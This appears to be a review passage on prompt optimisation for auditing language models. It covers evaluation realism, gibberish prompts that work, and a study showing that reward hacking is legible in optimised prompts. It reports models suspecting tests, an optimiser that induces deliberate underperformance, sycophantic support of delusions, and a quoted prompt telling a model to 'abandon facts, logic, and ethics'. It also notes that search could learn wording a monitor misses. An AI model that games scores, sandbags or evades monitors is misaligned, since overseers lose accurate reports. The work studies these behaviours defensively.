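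*ADAPT* improves the search for strong activations. It grows several groups of prompts separately, one token at a time, then refines them by swapping in tokens chosen using gradients or the model's own predictions. Keeping the groups separate stops the search from settling too early on minor variations of one prompt. On 486 features of Google's Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT produced stronger activations than EPO for 79% of features and than a plain gradient search for 70%. These comparisons ignore fluency, which puts EPO at a disadvantage because it also optimises for fluent prompts.

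The same paper tested adding a fluency penalty to the plain gradient search. The penalty lowered activations, and larger penalties lowered them more. Three raters, one of them an author, judged how clearly prompts for 60 features showed what each feature responds to. The penalty made no significant difference to their ratings. Prompts with higher activations were easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.65 for the search without a penalty. At least for internal features, then, finding the pattern a feature responds to helped readers more than making the prompt fluent.

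Auditors still have a reason to want fluent prompts, because unnatural ones don't show how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. They can show that the behaviour can be triggered, and sometimes which cues trigger it. For example, the neuron for "example" responded strongly to the misspelling "exmaple" and to redundant phrases such as "ie for example", which suggests that it adds up several cues. Requiring low perplexity doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs either, because almost any exact sentence is rare, so Rahn and colleagues searched over categories of ordinary queries instead.

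### Whether the model takes the prompt for a test

Even a fluent prompt can look like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it suspected a test, especially when scenarios were strange. If a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, the behaviour a search finds may not occur with real users.

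Recent studies have tried to make automated audits more realistic using Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a situation and plays the user while another responds. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) ran audits from 149 starting instructions and used critiques to refine them. The realism win rate in the table is the share of comparisons between an audit and a real transcript in which a judge mistakes the audit for genuine use. If judges couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%.

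| Model under audit | Standard Petri | With refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The models also showed fewer signs of recognising a test, although the change was less clear for GPT-5.5, which had shown very few to begin with. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for the other three models and fell for GPT-5.5, and the kind of behaviour changed too. An audit's realism can therefore affect which behaviours appear as well as how high they score.

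Materials from real deployments seem to improve realism more than refinement does. In a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers supplied the auditor with system prompts, tool definitions and code from actual deployments. In audits for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), this raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of hacking didn't change significantly, so models may not have been holding back much in the less realistic audits.

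These studies changed whole audits and didn't check whether a search for a trait drifts towards prompts that look like tests. There is reason to expect some drift, in a direction that depends on the trait. The search should favour prompts that look genuine if the model hides the trait when it suspects a test, and prompts that look artificial if the model puts the trait on for testers. A search can also aim to cause suspicion. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an optimiser model saw the target's accuracy after each attempt and wrote new prompts meant to make the target suspect a test and underperform on purpose. A researcher could check for drift by asking the target model, in a separate conversation, whether the leading prompt at each step looks like a test.

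The model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so its silence is only weak evidence that it hasn't. According to another post on Anthropic's blog, a striking transcript is evidence about deployment only if a similar situation could plausibly arise there and the model would behave the same way outside the audit.

### Unreadable prompts that work

A natural prompt might still owe its effect to something other than its meaning, and the best evidence for this possibility comes from prompts with little meaning at all. *Prompts have evil twins* began with ordinary prompts and searched for garbled ones that do the same thing. The researchers sampled 100 replies y to an ordinary prompt p* from the model Vicuna-7B. They then looked for a prompt p with a low value of

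average of [ln P(y | p*) − ln P(y | p)]

The estimated Kullback–Leibler divergence between two prompts is zero when both make the replies equally likely. For "Name two ways to aerate soil.", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7, which means a typical reply was about 40 times less likely under the garbled prompt than under the original. GPT-4, after reading the same 100 replies, guessed that the prompt was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" The divergence for this guess was 19.4, which means a typical reply was hundreds of millions of times less likely under it than under the original.

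The garbled prompts also worked on other models. The researchers gave 100 of them to models from several companies and had GPT-4 rate whether each reply answered the original prompt. On Vicuna itself, 71 earned the top rating, compared with 75 on Google's Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. These are old models, but the results show that such prompts don't depend only on one network's quirks.

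However, many of the twins aren't completely unreadable. "Aerate soil" is still readable in the example above, and a capable model could guess the rest. The transfer test didn't try the recognisable words alone, so it is unclear how much the strange tokens contributed. The earlier finding that blanking out a token changes the output more in a garbled prompt suggests that they matter. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) found that the last token in machine-made prompts had a strong effect on the output, while a small but consistent share of the earlier tokens could be removed.

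Penalising unnatural text made the twins less accurate. The search with this penalty found a closer match than the ordinary search for only 30% of prompts. Restricting the search to common English fragments removed many strange characters, but didn't clearly make the matches better or worse.

Deleting words can also improve a prompt. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, started with worked examples of a task and used an evolutionary search to remove up to four tokens at a time. Their method, PromptQuine, can't add words or change their order. The table gives average accuracy on six text-classification tasks with Llama 3 8B. Promptbreeder, like EvoPrompt, is an evolutionary search in which a language model writes the new prompts.

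| Prompt | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| With EvoPrompt's instructions | 73.6% | not tested |
| With Promptbreeder's instructions | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| Pruned by PromptQuine | 77.5% | 81.3% |

When the prompt had one example, about two-fifths of the improvement over the original prompt came from a single task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones. The lead over Promptbreeder was small until the prompt had four examples. Even so, text that looked like gibberish did at least as well as carefully written instructions.

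The pruned prompts kept more structure than they seem to. Many still contained answer labels, such as "great" for a positive review. Removing the labels lowered accuracy slightly, and removing the whole answer line usually lowered it much more. But Wang and colleagues found that pruning sometimes raised the accuracy of prompts with random labels, especially on a 70-billion-parameter model, and they have no explanation for this. On one task, accuracy after pruning ranged from 60.8% to 75.1% depending on formatting details such as separators and signal words.

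In a preliminary test on arithmetic problems with the older model InstructGPT, the researchers pruned a well-known prompt to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", and accuracy rose from 81.5% to 86.7%. The shorter prompt's request is still clear, but its wording gives no reason to expect higher accuracy than with the grammatical original.

### Reward hacking in plain words

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, reached a more encouraging result with GEPA. (An earlier version of the paper had "Misalignment" in its title.) They ran the search on three tasks with flawed scores:

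- In Hinted MMLU, half of a set of multiple-choice questions include a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the score rewards the hinted answer.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about delusional ideas. Notes on past conversations reveal whether each user trusts AI or is sceptical of it, and the score rewards agreeing with the trusting ones.
- In Word Chain, the model links two words through common phrases and lists reasons why each link might be invalid. A judge model reads the whole reply, so admitting a weakness can cost points.

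The target was the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the optimisers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. Many of the winning prompts plainly state the behaviour they are meant to produce. One, for hints in which the user suggests an answer, contains the instruction "Abandon facts, logic, and ethics to support this option." With that prompt, the model gave the hinted wrong answer 96% of the time.

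Biddulph and Carroll also trained the same model's weights on the same scores with reinforcement learning. They compared how often, when a hack occurred, a judge could find it stated in the prompt or in the trained model's written reasoning. The judge found it more consistently in the prompts in all three settings. In Word Chain, at comparable rates of hacking, the judge found the hack 93% of the time in prompts from searches that had asked the optimiser to look for hacks, and 1% of the time in the reasoning. In Targeted Sycophancy, it found the hack about 45% of the time in the reasoning of the models that hacked most. A different judge would probably have put this at about 75%, still below the figure for prompts.

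The design somewhat favours prompts over written reasoning. The researchers deliberately chose hacks that a model can carry out without reasoning in writing, so the trained model had no need to mention them. For complicated exploits in programming tasks, they expect prompts to be about as revealing as written reasoning.

If the wording explains the hack, deleting the relevant lines should reduce it. Biddulph and Carroll described the hack to Gemini 3 Pro and had the model remove anything in the prompt that might cause it. Hacking fell, and performance on the researchers' intended goal rose. In Word Chain, the hacking rate fell from 47% to 25%. When they gave Gemini only a general definition of hacking, the rate fell only to 43%, because Gemini did not identify lines such as "Do NOT include critique" as a problem. A person who knew that users had asked for a critique would probably have caught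 such lines. In the other two settings, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

They also shortened the prompts by removing lines that didn't affect the score. Prompts could be cut by more than half, keep at least 95% of their reward and still state the hack. The shorter wording is easier to trust as an explanation because fewer of its lines are irrelevant to the score.

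A prompt can leave out behaviour that the score rewards. If the target model already hacks as much as the score rewards, the optimiser does not need to describe the hack in the prompt. This happened in an early version of Word Chain, where the model rarely criticised its own work whatever the prompt. A single prompt also holds a limited amount of information. In two of the three settings, no prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning, so the prompts leave out whatever else the trained model learned to reach its higher score. The study also used only one target model.

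In rare cases, a prompt caused hacking indirectly. One described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy the script's answer more often. Another asked for jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", and the model began to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. In most of these cases, the instruction was left over after Gemini had removed the main description of the hack. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice the odd instructions. That seems likely for a short prompt but less likely for one of 195 lines, the length GEPA reached on Terminal-Bench.

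A prompt can also describe a hack that doesn't happen. For one type of hint, the optimised prompts instructed the model to repeat an earlier answer, but the user's message told it not to rely on that answer, and the model often followed the user's message. When the researchers removed the user's instruction, the average reward under one such prompt rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

### Why some prompts explain themselves

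The garbled twins and the explicit GEPA prompts come from different kinds of search. A search that swaps or deletes tokens keeps any edit that raises the score, regardless of its meaning. In GEPA, the optimiser model writes an instruction based on a hypothesis about what raises the score, and the score rises only if the target model can interpret that instruction. The wording is therefore much more likely to explain the effect.

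A fluency penalty on a token search makes the text more predictable but doesn't tie its meaning to its effect, which fits the raters' verdict in ADAPT. Having a language model write fluent prompts doesn't guarantee that link either. Agrawal and colleagues' prompt with facts about honey and the Nile is easy to read, but hardly anyone would predict that it ruins a model's mathematics.

That prompt still had to describe the task correctly, so an open instruction to give wrong answers would have broken the rules. Dai and colleagues told their optimiser not to name the trait, which also favoured indirect prompts. Safety training may have a similar effect. Biddulph and Carroll found that their optimisers tended not to suggest hacks, and three of their four versions of GEPA explicitly asked for them. Without that request, the search found the hack much less often in Targeted Sycophancy and Word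 Chain. Only one such run in Word Chain led to frequent hacking, and its prompts stated the hack 32% of the time, compared with 93% when the optimiser was allowed to be blunt. One run can't establish that safety training makes prompts less direct, but the difference is in the expected direction.

A researcher can test whether a prompt works through its meaning by asking someone who hasn't seen the scores to restate it in plain words, then running the restatement on held-out questions. If the effect remains, the meaning is enough to produce it. If it disappears, the effect probably depends on the exact wording or on something the person restating it missed.

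Developers who want to read prompts for signs of hacking should also keep that check's results out of the score. Penalising the search whenever a monitor detected a hack could stop the hacking, but it could also lead the search to wording that still causes the hack and that the monitor doesn't recognise.
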